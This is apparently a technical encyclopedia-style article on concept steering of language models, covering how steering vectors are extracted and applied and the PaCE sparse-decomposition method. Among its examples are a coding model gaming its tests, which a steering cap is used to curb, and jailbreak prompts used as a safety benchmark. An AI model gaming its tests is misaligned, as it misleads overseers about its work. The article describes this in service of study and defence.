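# Concept steering of language models by parsimonious vector interventions: methods, reliability and side effects

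## Hidden states and the basic operations of steering

Concept steering is a family of techniques that change what a language model writes by altering its internal state, the numbers it computes as it runs. A researcher first finds a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a concept or behaviour such as cheerfulness, weddings, flattery or refusing a request. The researcher then adds that vector to the model's internal state, subtracts it, or removes the part of the state that lies along it. The weights, the much larger set of numbers fixed in training, do not change. An intervention is parsimonious when it represents or changes as few concepts as possible, so that the rest of the state stays the same.

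Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Without steering, their model continued the opening "I hate you because" with an insult. They then subtracted the model's internal state on the word "Hate" from its state on the word "Love", and added the difference to its internal state while it read the same opening. This time the model continued with a declaration of love.

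### From tokens to hidden states

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt, and each layer in a stack then revises that list. The list for one token at one layer is the token's hidden state, or activation. Each hidden state in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that Turner and colleagues used, has 1,600 numbers. Small models have hundreds, and large ones can have tens of thousands (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

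A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the states of earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's state on its own. Neither part overwrites what it finds. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update for token *i* at one layer as

a = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = a + MLP(a)

and both lines have the form "old state plus a contribution". The hidden state at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the layers below have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. At the top of the stack, one last matrix (the unembedding) turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

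A steering vector is added to a model's hidden state between two layers. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, define the step as replacing the hidden state h with h + v at a chosen layer, often for every token that the model generates. The change affects all later layers and, through attention, later tokens. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the change persists unless a later layer cancels it. Changing the state at one token can also affect text far beyond it. Zhu and Zhu found that steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering every generated token.

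### Concepts as directions

None of this explains why adding a list of numbers should make text more affectionate. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form that most later work uses. Each concept has its own direction, and a hidden state is a weighted sum:

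h = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + β₃r₃ + … + remainder

Here r₁ might be the direction for "weddings" and β₁ the degree to which weddings are present. The remainder, which Zhu and Zhu include, covers whatever the chosen directions leave out. The formula contains two separate assumptions, as Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024): concepts combine by addition, and a concept's intensity corresponds to the length of its contribution. Steering relies on both, since adding a vector is supposed to add the concept, and doubling the vector is supposed to give more of the same concept rather than a different one.

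Use of the linear representation hypothesis has grown faster than the evidence for it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts five papers that used the term up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, a large share of which assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. The survey also distinguishes the claim that all concepts have directions, which has known counterexamples, from the claim that some do. Steering a given concept requires only that this concept has a direction in the chosen model at the chosen layer. Even then, linearity is an approximation, since *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) constructs a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

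A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model trained on a large part of the written record presumably needs more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. This causes interference, because when one concept is active, every concept whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. If each concept is rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, so interference does little harm. The 2022 paper showed superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data. When features were common, a network with two dimensions represented the two most important of five and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it began to store the others as well, in directions that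 were no longer all perpendicular.

The researchers who obtained those toy results were unsure how far they carry over to full-sized models. Such models do at least have enough room, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers can read the features only linearly. Superposition was also the standard explanation for single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. That explanation now looks weaker, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, the small networks that researchers train to find concept directions. Their result concerns neurons inside the MLP, but most steering takes place in the residual stream, where individual coordinates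 have no special status.

### Addition, projection and clamping

Nearly every intervention in the literature builds on one of three operations. If v is a concept vector of length 1, the component of the hidden state h along v is the dot product v·h, which multiplies the matching entries of v and h and sums the results. It measures how far h extends along v.

- Addition replaces h with h + αv. The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept.
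- Orthogonal projection replaces h with h − (v·h)v. It measures the component along v and subtracts exactly that much.
- Clamping replaces h with h + (c − v·h)v, which sets the component to a chosen value c whatever it was before.

A hidden state with two numbers is enough to illustrate these operations. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The length of v is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and v·h = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

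| Operation | Calculation | New hidden state | Component along v afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 1.5 | (2, 1) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (2.9, 2.2) | 3.5 |
| Orthogonal projection | (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Clamping, c = 5 | (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |

All three move h along v and leave the part perpendicular to v alone. Projection is the same thing as clamping to zero.

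Suppose a second token has hidden state (−1, 2), with a component of 1 along v. Addition moves the two tokens' components to 3.5 and 2.5, keeping the gap between them, while clamping sets both to 5. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats the remaining gap as a major limitation of addition, because the method ignores how much of the behaviour is already present and the same α can therefore leave different prompts at different levels. Clamping removes that variation, but it also erases differences between tokens that the model may have been using.

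One-sided versions are a compromise that changes the component only when it is past a threshold. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) capped the component along a "hacking" direction to stop a coding model from gaming its tests. With a cap of 1.5, the first token's component in the example above drops from 2 to 1.5, which gives the state (1.7, 0.6), and the second token's component stays at 1. A floor raises low values and leaves high ones unchanged. A well-placed threshold leaves most tokens unchanged, so capping disturbs the model less than adding the same vector everywhere.

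Superposition complicates all of these operations. Suppose a second concept has the direction u = (1, 0), which is not perpendicular to v. The component of h along u starts at 2. Addition along v raises it to 2.9, and projection cuts it to 0.8, so a projection meant to delete only the first concept also removes 60 per cent of the component for the second. Two directions in a real model usually overlap far less than these two, but there are very many of them. Oblique projection is meant to avoid this damage by first splitting the state into non-perpendicular concept components and then removing only the unwanted ones.

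Steering strengths from different papers are rarely comparable, because adding a vector with strength α shifts the hidden state by α times the vector's length, and many authors do not rescale their vectors to length 1.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and weight editing

A prompt also changes hidden states, but it does so by adding tokens. Each new token has its own hidden states, which influence later tokens through attention. Steering changes states that are already there. Zhu and Zhu proved that, for a single attention head with the surrounding states held fixed and a mild condition on its weights, some shift of an existing token produces exactly the same output as adding a prompt token. They did not extend the proof to a whole model.

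Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights for every later input. Weight editing also changes the weights, but more locally, for instance to alter one stored fact. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and an operator can switch it on for one request or token and off for the next.

The distinction between steering and changing a model's parameters is less sharp mathematically. A typical step inside a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) classifies methods by which of these they change: local fine-tuning changes both, the popular low-cost variant LoRA changes W, and steering changes only b. This is true of steering by addition, since adding αv to the output has the same effect as replacing b with b + αv. Projection doesn't fit this classification because it multiplies the state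 by a fixed matrix, which is equivalent to a permanent change to W.

Steering takes little compute and can be combined with the alternatives. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports that making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two. The paper also tests how vectors and system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text) work together on Llama 2 Chat, a chat model from Meta. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of answers showing corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, was 0.57 with neither, 0.79 with a suitable prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both.

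### Origins

The idea goes back to word embeddings. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The method worked, but inconsistently. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on one analogy test and under 30 per cent on a larger one. Researchers working on images found similar vectors, including one that added smiles to faces.

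The first attempts to steer language models relied on search. The Plug-and-Play Language Model of 2020 used a separate classifier to nudge activations towards a target attribute, and in 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by gradient descent, running a new optimisation for each vector. Activation Addition, introduced by Turner and colleagues in 2023, needs no search. It runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result at the same layer during a new run. Contrastive Activation Addition, introduced by Panickssery and colleagues later that year, averages the difference over many pairs of prompts to reduce noise and adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

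Anyone who uses a steering vector has to answer three questions, all of which arise in these early experiments. The first is whether the target behaviour changed. With Turner and colleagues' wedding vector, it clearly did. At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without the vector.

Steering does not always have the intended effect. When Turner and colleagues tried a range of other topics, steering made completions more relevant to all of them except "art". In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the same method that clearly raised corrigibility slightly lowered the score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to raise it.

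On OPT, an open model from Meta, Activation Addition lowered the average toxicity of continuations from 0.134 to 0.112, but the measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

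## How a concept vector is obtained

The vectors in those early experiments mostly came from subtracting one set of hidden states from another. Researchers have since added other methods, which need different data and can give quite different vectors for the same concept in the same model.

### Difference of means

This method needs one set of texts that show the concept and one set that do not. If h(x) is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token when the model reads text x, the concept vector is

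v = average of h(x) over texts with the concept − average of h(x) over texts without it

Suppose a model with two-dimensional hidden states processes two questions, each paired once with a cheerful answer and once with a neutral one.

| | Cheerful | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (5, 4) | (3, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Question 2 | (4, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, −3) |
| Average | (4.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) | (2, 0) |

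The concept vector is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. The second number varies more than the first, but that variation is unrelated to cheerfulness and cancels in the averages. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) justifies averaging on the grounds that unrelated variation cancels over many samples, as long as the two sets differ only in the target behaviour.

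It is hard to find texts that differ only in the concept. If the cheerful texts also happen to be shorter, the vector will partly represent shortness. The comparison texts therefore matter as much as the ones that show the concept. To get a vector for a single word, researchers often take the hidden state at the last token of a request such as "Tell me about dogs" and subtract the average hidden state for the same request with other words. The essay *Who else is steering* emphasizes the choice of these other words, because a vector for "dogs" computed against other animals may differ from one computed against abstract nouns.

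When the texts are paired, as in the table, averaging the differences within each pair gives the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) also applies this average to gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the model's prediction.

### Principal components and probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) can start from the same pairs. It looks for the direction along which the differences d₁, d₂, … are largest overall, that is, the unit vector v that maximises

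(v·d₁)² + (v·d₂)² + …

In the table, the direction (1, 0) scores 2² + 2² = 8 and the direction (0, 1) scores 3² + 3² = 18. PCA therefore picks (0, 1), which corresponds to the second number and is unrelated to cheerfulness. Im and Li saw signs of the same failure in real models, where PCA may struggle if the hidden states vary mostly in a direction nearly perpendicular to the useful one. PCA also does not determine the sign of the direction, since v and −v score the same, so the researcher has to check against labelled texts which of the two means "more cheerful".

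A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the text shows the concept. In the common logistic version the predicted probability is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training fits the weights w and the offset b to labelled hidden states, and w, rescaled to length 1, becomes the concept vector. The probe needs labels but no pairs. A least-squares probe fitted to the four states in the table gives weights proportional to (10, −1), slightly tilted from the difference of means. Within each group, a high first number goes on balance with a high second number, so the probe subtracts a little of the second to get a cleaner reading of the first.

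A vector that gives a clean reading of a concept is useful for detection but isn't necessarily the best one for steering, as the post *The best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering* argues using overlapping concepts. In the earlier example, where v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (1, 0) stand for two concepts, adding v also raises the reading for u by 0.6. Adding (0, 1) raises the reading for v by 0.8 and leaves the reading for u unchanged. The most "surgical" steering vector is thus perpendicular to the directions of all the other concepts, and it equals v only if the concepts don't overlap. Superposition implies that there are more concepts than dimensions, so in general no exact solution exists and the argument holds only loosely.

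No formula has consistently performed best. Im and Li proved that the mean of differences is the best choice under their assumptions, and in their experiments it beat PCA and classifiers on most tasks. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, later found difference of means and PCA within about a point of each other on a set of 512 concepts. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, got their best results from PCA on differences after subtracting the average difference, a step that would leave only the irrelevant second number in the table above.

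### Vectors trained by gradient descent

All these methods work from hidden states alone and ignore what the model writes once somebody adds the vector. The alternative is to train the vector on the output. The researcher freezes the model's weights, adds a vector v at the chosen layer, and adjusts v step by step so that the desired text becomes more probable. The data are prompts x, each with a response y⁺ that shows the concept. The likelihood objective is to maximise

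log p(y⁺ | x, v)

summed over the examples, where p is the probability that the steered model gives to the response. A preference objective also uses a neutral response y⁻ to each prompt. In its simplest form it minimises

−log σ( log p(y⁺ | x, v) − log p(y⁻ | x, v) )

which pushes v to make the concept response more probable than the neutral one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a two-way version, reference-free preference steering (RePS). It trains the vector to bring the concept out when added and to suppress it when an orthogonal projection removes that direction from the hidden state.

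Sparse autoencoders and single neurons supply ready-made vectors as well, which a researcher selects instead of computing.

### From a trait description to a vector

Writing contrasting texts by hand is slow. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the work in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a project from Anthropic on character traits such as sycophancy. The user supplies the name of a trait and a short description, and the pipeline does the rest:

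1. A language model writes pairs of opposed system prompts, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite, along with questions likely to bring the trait out and a rubric for scoring answers.
2. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of system prompt.
3. A judge model scores the answers against the rubric, and the pipeline discards those that did not follow their system prompt.
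4. The pipeline averages the hidden states over the tokens of each remaining answer, at every layer, and takes the difference of means.
5. The researchers test the vectors from different layers and keep the one that steers best.

Step 3 matters because a model often doesn't follow an instruction to show a trait such as malice, and its polite refusals would otherwise count as examples of that trait.

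*PERSONA* (2026) uses a similar pipeline and tests whether it matters which model writes the prompts. The vectors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model remained effective on a personality benchmark even when a small open model had written the prompts.

### Reading a prompt or reading an answer

The persona pipeline takes its hidden states from answers, where the trait appears. In July 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that answers are often a poor source. They kept the intervention fixed and varied only the text and tokens that supplied the hidden states. The text was a prompt (an instruction to show the behaviour, plus a question), the same prompt followed by a suitable answer, or the answer alone. From each text they took either the hidden state of the last token or the average over all tokens.

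The experiment covered 20 targets: 11 everyday things to mention (such as dogs or coffee), 7 moods and styles, refusal, and nonsense. Each vector was built from 16 source texts. Three steered models answered between 70 and 100 unrelated questions per target, and a judge model counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and was still readable. The judge's decisions matched independent labels for 87 per cent of a sample of outputs. The table gives success rates averaged over the methods of building a vector.

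| Source text | Tokens used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt | All | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | All | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer | Last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer | All | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

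Vectors taken from the last token of the prompt scored more than twice as high as vectors averaged over an answer, although the prompt contains no example of the behaviour. Qwen is a partial exception, since using the prompt and answer together worked slightly better. These are the best scores over a range of layers and strengths, which inflates the results for every condition. When Ye and colleagues chose those settings on one set of questions and tested on another, the last token of the prompt still beat the averaged answer by 20 to 29 percentage points.

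Their explanation is that a useful vector comes from the moment when the model is about to produce the behaviour, which they call the execution boundary. After the model writes "dog", its hidden states contain the information that a dog has been mentioned, but this doesn't necessarily make the model mention another. The distinction between having expressed a concept and being about to express it is less clear for styles. A cheerful answer has to stay cheerful from one word to the next, so the hidden states at some of its tokens also prepare the model to write more cheerful text.

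To separate the two, the researchers used tasks that finish in one step, such as giving the opposite of "big". Across 16 such tasks, hidden states from just before the answer steered far better than hidden states averaged over text that included the answer. This comparison changes the tokens used as well as the timing, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of timing. In another test, the researchers removed the component along the execution-boundary direction from vectors built from prompt and answer together. The success rate fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, including a drop from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma. On each model it stayed at roughly 60 per cent of its original value, so the boundary account explains a substantial part of what these vectors do, but far from all of it.

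The account did lead to a better recipe. A state at the execution boundary also contains the chat format, the question and the half-finished sentence. Ye and colleagues therefore gave the model an instruction to talk about dogs, some examples, and an answer that breaks off at "I feel less stressed with my". They then ran the same final question and broken-off answer without the instruction and examples, and subtracted:

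v = average of [h(full text) − h(final part alone)]

Tail subtraction is a difference of means in which the comparison text matches the original down to the last word. On Gemma, it reached a success rate of 0.863, compared with 0.601 for an ordinary contrast with texts that lack the target. The rate rose from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen.

Chen and colleagues had found the opposite for their persona traits, with answer tokens giving better vectors than prompt tokens. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the persona pipeline averages over answer tokens only but keeps the system prompt in context while the model writes the answer. None of the six conditions in the table tests this combination.

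Prepared text also worked better than a model's own output in a later case. Someone had asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that tended to get stuck in loops, better at mathematics. Astra generated short passages with and without repetition, built a direction from them and used it to edit Qwen's weights. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that the edit amounts to a form of activation steering, and found that the direction from these synthetic passages worked substantially better than one built from Qwen's real answers.

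### Choosing the token, the labels and the layers

The phrase "the last token of the prompt" is ambiguous. The chat format for Llama-3.1-8B ends every prompt with four tokens that carry no content: a marker that opens the assistant's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. Davarmanesh and colleagues built vectors from each and found that success rates varied widely. For fears (making the model talk like someone afraid of marriage, for example), the success rate was 74.5 per cent with the opening marker and 10.3 per cent with the closing marker. For moods, the closing marker did better, with 99.0 per cent against 72.5 per cent for the opening marker.

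A framework published in February 2026 chooses the token automatically and makes two further corrections. All three use the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. The training data for each concept are 400 short statements that the model has to comment on. Half of the prompts begin with a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage".

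- **Token.** At each layer, the framework takes the hidden state of whichever of the final tokens gives the most attention to the prefix.
- **Labels.** A standard probe labels every prompt with the prefix 1 and every other prompt 0. But a prefix about fear of snakes changes the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" far more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" The framework replaces the 1 with the amount of attention that the chosen token gives to the prefix, so a prompt on which the prefix had little influence gets a low label.
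- **Layers.** The framework shuffles the attention weights 500 times to see how much attention the prefix would get by chance. It ranks layers by how often the real figure is significantly higher, and steers the top ones.

The recursive feature machine, a non-linear relative of the probe, performed best of the extraction methods. It fits a flexible predictor of the label, finds the directions in hidden-state space that change the prediction most, refits with more emphasis on those directions, and repeats. The strongest direction at the end is the concept vector. The following table gives average scores, in per cent, over the 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B.

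| Method | Closing marker at every layer | Token chosen by attention | Chosen token and graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 49.3 | 78.2 | 94.8 |
| Logistic probe | 44.6 | 69.7 | – |
| Linear regression probe | 40.2 | 50.8 | 83.5 |
| Difference of means | 42.1 | 74.4 | does not use labels this way |
| First principal component | 40.9 | 73.8 | does not use labels this way |

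The claim that the framework steers about 95 per cent of concepts, against fewer than half for earlier methods, is based on the 94.8 in the first row. Davarmanesh and colleagues asked the steered model five questions for each concept and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each answer fitted the concept, yes or no. They tried several steering strengths and kept the best result for each question separately, so an operator who has to use one strength should expect a lower score. The figure is an average score, in which a concept that passes four of its five questions contributes 0.8.

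The baseline from the earlier work used the closing marker throughout. Switching to the opening marker alone would have raised the recursive feature machine from 49.3 to 61.3 per cent. The gain from graded labels seems robust on this model, since giving the ordinary labels the same wider range of strengths barely narrowed the gap. On Llama-3.1-70B, however, graded labels lowered the average from 83.0 to 72.5 per cent, and they matched the ordinary labels only with three times the training data.

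Layer selection contributed nothing to the main result, because steering the 8-billion-parameter model worked best when applied to every layer except the first, which the researchers had excluded from the start. On Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, though steering half of them worked nearly as well. The signal was strongest in the middle layers of the small model, the earlier layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the later layers of the larger Qwen models, so a rule for choosing layers based on one model may fail on another. A vector can also be taken from one layer and applied at a different one, and Ye and colleagues searched over the two separately.

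### Trained vectors against difference of means

Researchers still dispute whether training a vector by gradient descent is worthwhile. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan argue for training because large contrastive datasets are often impractical to build and may capture spurious correlations. They trained vectors on a single example each, and these vectors influenced safety-relevant behaviour. Training also directly optimizes the change in output that the user wants, and benchmark comparisons have tended to favour it. If a trained vector succeeds where a difference of means fails at the same layer, then adding a vector there can work, and the fault was in the method used to find it.

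The main concern with training is that the objective rewards any v that makes the desired text more probable, whether or not v represents the concept anywhere else in the model. Hewitt trained the vector that steers towards four different tasks at four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered well for their own task, but whose sum steered for an unrelated one. Vectors that represented separate concepts in the way the linear representation hypothesis describes would not behave like that.

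However, difference of means does not guarantee a vector with a predictable effect. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the transformer architecture, points out that although the residual stream is additive, every layer above the intervention processes the changed state non-linearly. The note concludes that steering methods must be judged by their empirical results, and this applies to a vector computed from averaged hidden states as much as to a trained one.

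Those results do not yet settle whether training produces a better vector than difference of means. Im and Li compared the mean of differences with principal components and classifiers, and neither Davarmanesh and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues included a vector trained on the model's output. Their work does show how easily such a comparison could mislead, because a better choice of token raised difference of means by 32 points in one study, and tail subtraction raised it by 14 to 26 points in the other. If a trained vector beats a difference of means taken from the wrong token, the choice of token may explain the gap. Training is a reasonable first choice on present evidence for someone who only wants to change the behaviour. Someone who wants to learn about the model from the vector has more reason to start from a difference of means with closely matched texts, because it is at least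 clear what went into the average.

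## Removing a concept by sparse decomposition

Removing a concept with a steering vector alone can damage other concepts that overlap with it, because the method doesn't adjust for what else is in the hidden state. Parsimonious methods are meant to prevent this, but "parsimonious" has three meanings, and a method may fit only one of them.

"Parsimonious" can mean that an intervention describes a hidden state with few concepts. A researcher starts with a dictionary of thousands of concept vectors, finds a few whose weighted sum approximates the state (a sparse code), and edits the weights. The term can also mean that the steering vector itself is built from few parts, such as a handful of features that a sparse autoencoder has learned.

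Finally, it can mean changing the state little or rarely. The caps described earlier do this by leaving the state unchanged at most tokens. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) tested a similar idea for making GPT-2 and Gemma less toxic. Steering only on some inputs worked about as well on Gemma as steering all the time, but steering only at some tokens was less effective and did worse than older methods.

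Parsimonious Concept Engineering (PaCE) uses a parsimonious description of the model's state but intervenes extensively, removing up to 50 concepts at 19 layers for every token the model generates.

### Why a dictionary helps

In a toy model with two-dimensional hidden states, "red" has the direction (1, 0) and "apple" the direction (0.6, 0.8). The two overlap, perhaps because so many apples in the training text were red. The hidden state for "red apple" is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). The aim is to remove "red" and keep "apple", which would leave (0.6, 0.8).

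Orthogonal projection subtracts the entire component along red, which is 1.6, and leaves (0, 0.8). But only 1 of that 1.6 came from red, and the other 0.6 came from apple. The projection therefore removes part of apple too, leaving a component of 0.64 along it, whereas a plain apple has a component of 1.

Addition would give the right answer if we knew to subtract exactly 1 × red, but the same strength is wrong for other states. It turns a plain apple into (−0.4, 0.8) and removes only one unit of red from a state that has three.

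Oblique projection first works out how much of each concept the state contains, by solving

a × (1, 0) + b × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

The second number gives 0.8b = 0.8, so b = 1, and then a + 0.6 = 1.6 gives a = 1. Subtracting 1 × red leaves (0.6, 0.8), the plain apple. Like every apple in this model, this state has a component of 0.6 along red, so a probe for red would still give a positive reading. Oblique projection therefore suits someone who wants the concept gone from the output, but not someone who needs to erase every trace of it.

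The calculation works only because "apple" is in the dictionary. Without "apple", the best fit would assign the whole 1.6 to red, and removing red would again be the same as orthogonal projection. A real hidden state may contain dozens of concepts, and the dictionary has to include all those that overlap with the target.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) derives how quickly small overlaps add up when each concept is read off separately with a dot product. Suppose that K of the n concepts in a dictionary are active, with independent intensities that average zero and have variance σ². The expected squared error, summed over all n readings, is

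Kσ²(n − 1)μ

where μ is the average squared overlap between two dictionary vectors. For 10,000 random directions in 5,120 dimensions (the size of the hidden states in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2), μ is about 1/5,120. The total squared error is then almost twice Kσ², the total squared intensity of the concepts that are really there. Each single reading is only slightly off, but vectors for related words overlap far more than random ones do.

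### PaCE step by step

Luo, Ding and colleagues turned oblique projection into a working method in *PaCE* (2024). The method builds the dictionary once for each model, labels it once for each task, and decomposes hidden states while the model runs.

1. They took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English, as their concepts. GPT-4 wrote about 30 short scenarios for each word, more than 1.2 million sentences in all. One scenario for "excited" is about receiving a surprise gift.
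2. The target model reads each scenario in a fixed template, and they record the hidden state of the last token at each layer. They subtract hidden states for other concepts, rescale the differences to length 1, and use the first principal component as the concept vector.
3. For each task, GPT-4 labels concepts as benign or undesirable and ranks them. When the task is to remove toxic content, "harmful" is undesirable, while "bird" and "laptop" are benign. PaCE targets the 50 concepts that rank as most undesirable.
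4. When a prompt arrives, PaCE writes the hidden state h at each chosen layer as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a residual r: h = c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ + r.
5. It sets the coefficients of the undesirable concepts to zero, keeps all the others, adds the residual back and passes the new state to the next layer.

The last step amounts to

new h = h − (sum of cᵢvᵢ over the undesirable concepts)

so PaCE never changes a benign component. The thousands of benign vectors are there to account for parts of the state that the fit would otherwise attribute to an undesirable concept.

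Luo and colleagues keep the residual, which users of sparse coding often discard as noise, because it may hold information that no concept vector covers, such as grammar. Keeping it protects the model's fluency, but also leaves in the state anything harmful that the dictionary doesn't cover.

The arbitrary sign of a principal component does not affect PaCE, because reversing the vector also reverses the sign of its coefficient and leaves their product unchanged.

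The experiments used the 10,000 most frequent concepts and not all 40,000, since safety scores hardly rose beyond a dictionary of 9,000. That is still about twice as many vectors as the larger model's hidden states have dimensions. The state therefore has infinitely many exact decompositions, and PaCE needs a rule for choosing one. It uses the elastic net, which minimises

½‖h − (c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ)‖² + α[ τ(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|) + ½(1 − τ)(c₁² + … + cₙ²) ]

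The first term is half the squared length of the residual, so minimising it favours a close fit. The sum of absolute values penalises every non-zero coefficient and pushes small ones to exactly zero, which makes the code sparse. The sum of squares makes the solution more stable by dividing the weight between nearly identical vectors. With the absolute values alone, that split would be almost arbitrary. The number α sets the overall penalty, and τ sets the balance between its two parts. Luo and colleagues chose α = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, so nearly all the penalty falls on absolute values.

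With these settings, the red-apple state gets coefficients of about 0.969 for both concepts, instead of the exact value of 1. Removing red then leaves (0.631, 0.8). The penalty has moved about 3 per cent of the red into the residual, which the removal leaves in place.

### How PaCE relates to addition and projection

Luo and colleagues present orthogonal projection and vector addition as special cases of their method. This is correct for orthogonal projection. If the dictionary contains only undesirable vectors and there is no penalty, the best fit is the part of the state that lies in their span, and removing that part is orthogonal projection.

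The claim about addition does not hold in the same way. They consider a dictionary with a single vector v of length 1 and a penalty λc² (ridge regression), and state that setting λ equal to the steering strength recovers addition. But the coefficient that minimises ‖h − cv‖² + λc² is, according to the proof in their own appendix,

c = (v·h) / (1 + λ)

and this depends on the hidden state h. With λ = 1, the method removes half the component along v, whatever that component is. It takes 0.8 away from the red apple, whose component along red is 1.6, and 0.3 from the plain apple, whose component is 0.6. Addition would take the same amount from both. Ridge regression with a fixed λ is a partial orthogonal projection.

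The proof shows only that, for any one state with a non-zero component along v, λ can be chosen to subtract any given amount. This is much weaker than the claim, because each state needs its own λ. Subtracting 1 from both apples takes λ = 0.6 for the red one and λ = −0.4 for the plain one. A negative λ rewards large coefficients, which a penalty is meant to limit.

PaCE does resemble addition for another reason, because its implementation solves for the coefficients only once, before the model writes the first token of its answer, and reuses them for every later token. It therefore subtracts the same vector at a given layer each time. In practice, PaCE uses the decomposition to compute a steering vector for each prompt and layer, then adds that vector. The coefficients stay the same even if the answer turns to a different subject halfway through.

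### Results on Llama 2

The original experiments used the chat versions of Llama 2, from 2023, so the figures are now useful mainly for comparing methods. The main test used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, from the SafeEdit benchmark. A classifier rated each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 100 (safe), and Luo and colleagues kept only the prompts on which the unsteered model scored below 50. This selection makes any intervention look somewhat better than it is, because almost any change to an answer chosen for being bad is likely to improve it.

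The benchmark has nine categories, including political sensitivity and physical harm. The safety scores below are averages of the category scores in *PaCE*. The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, to check for damage to general ability.

| Method | Safety, 7B | MMLU, 7B (%) | Seconds per token, 7B | Safety, 13B | MMLU, 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
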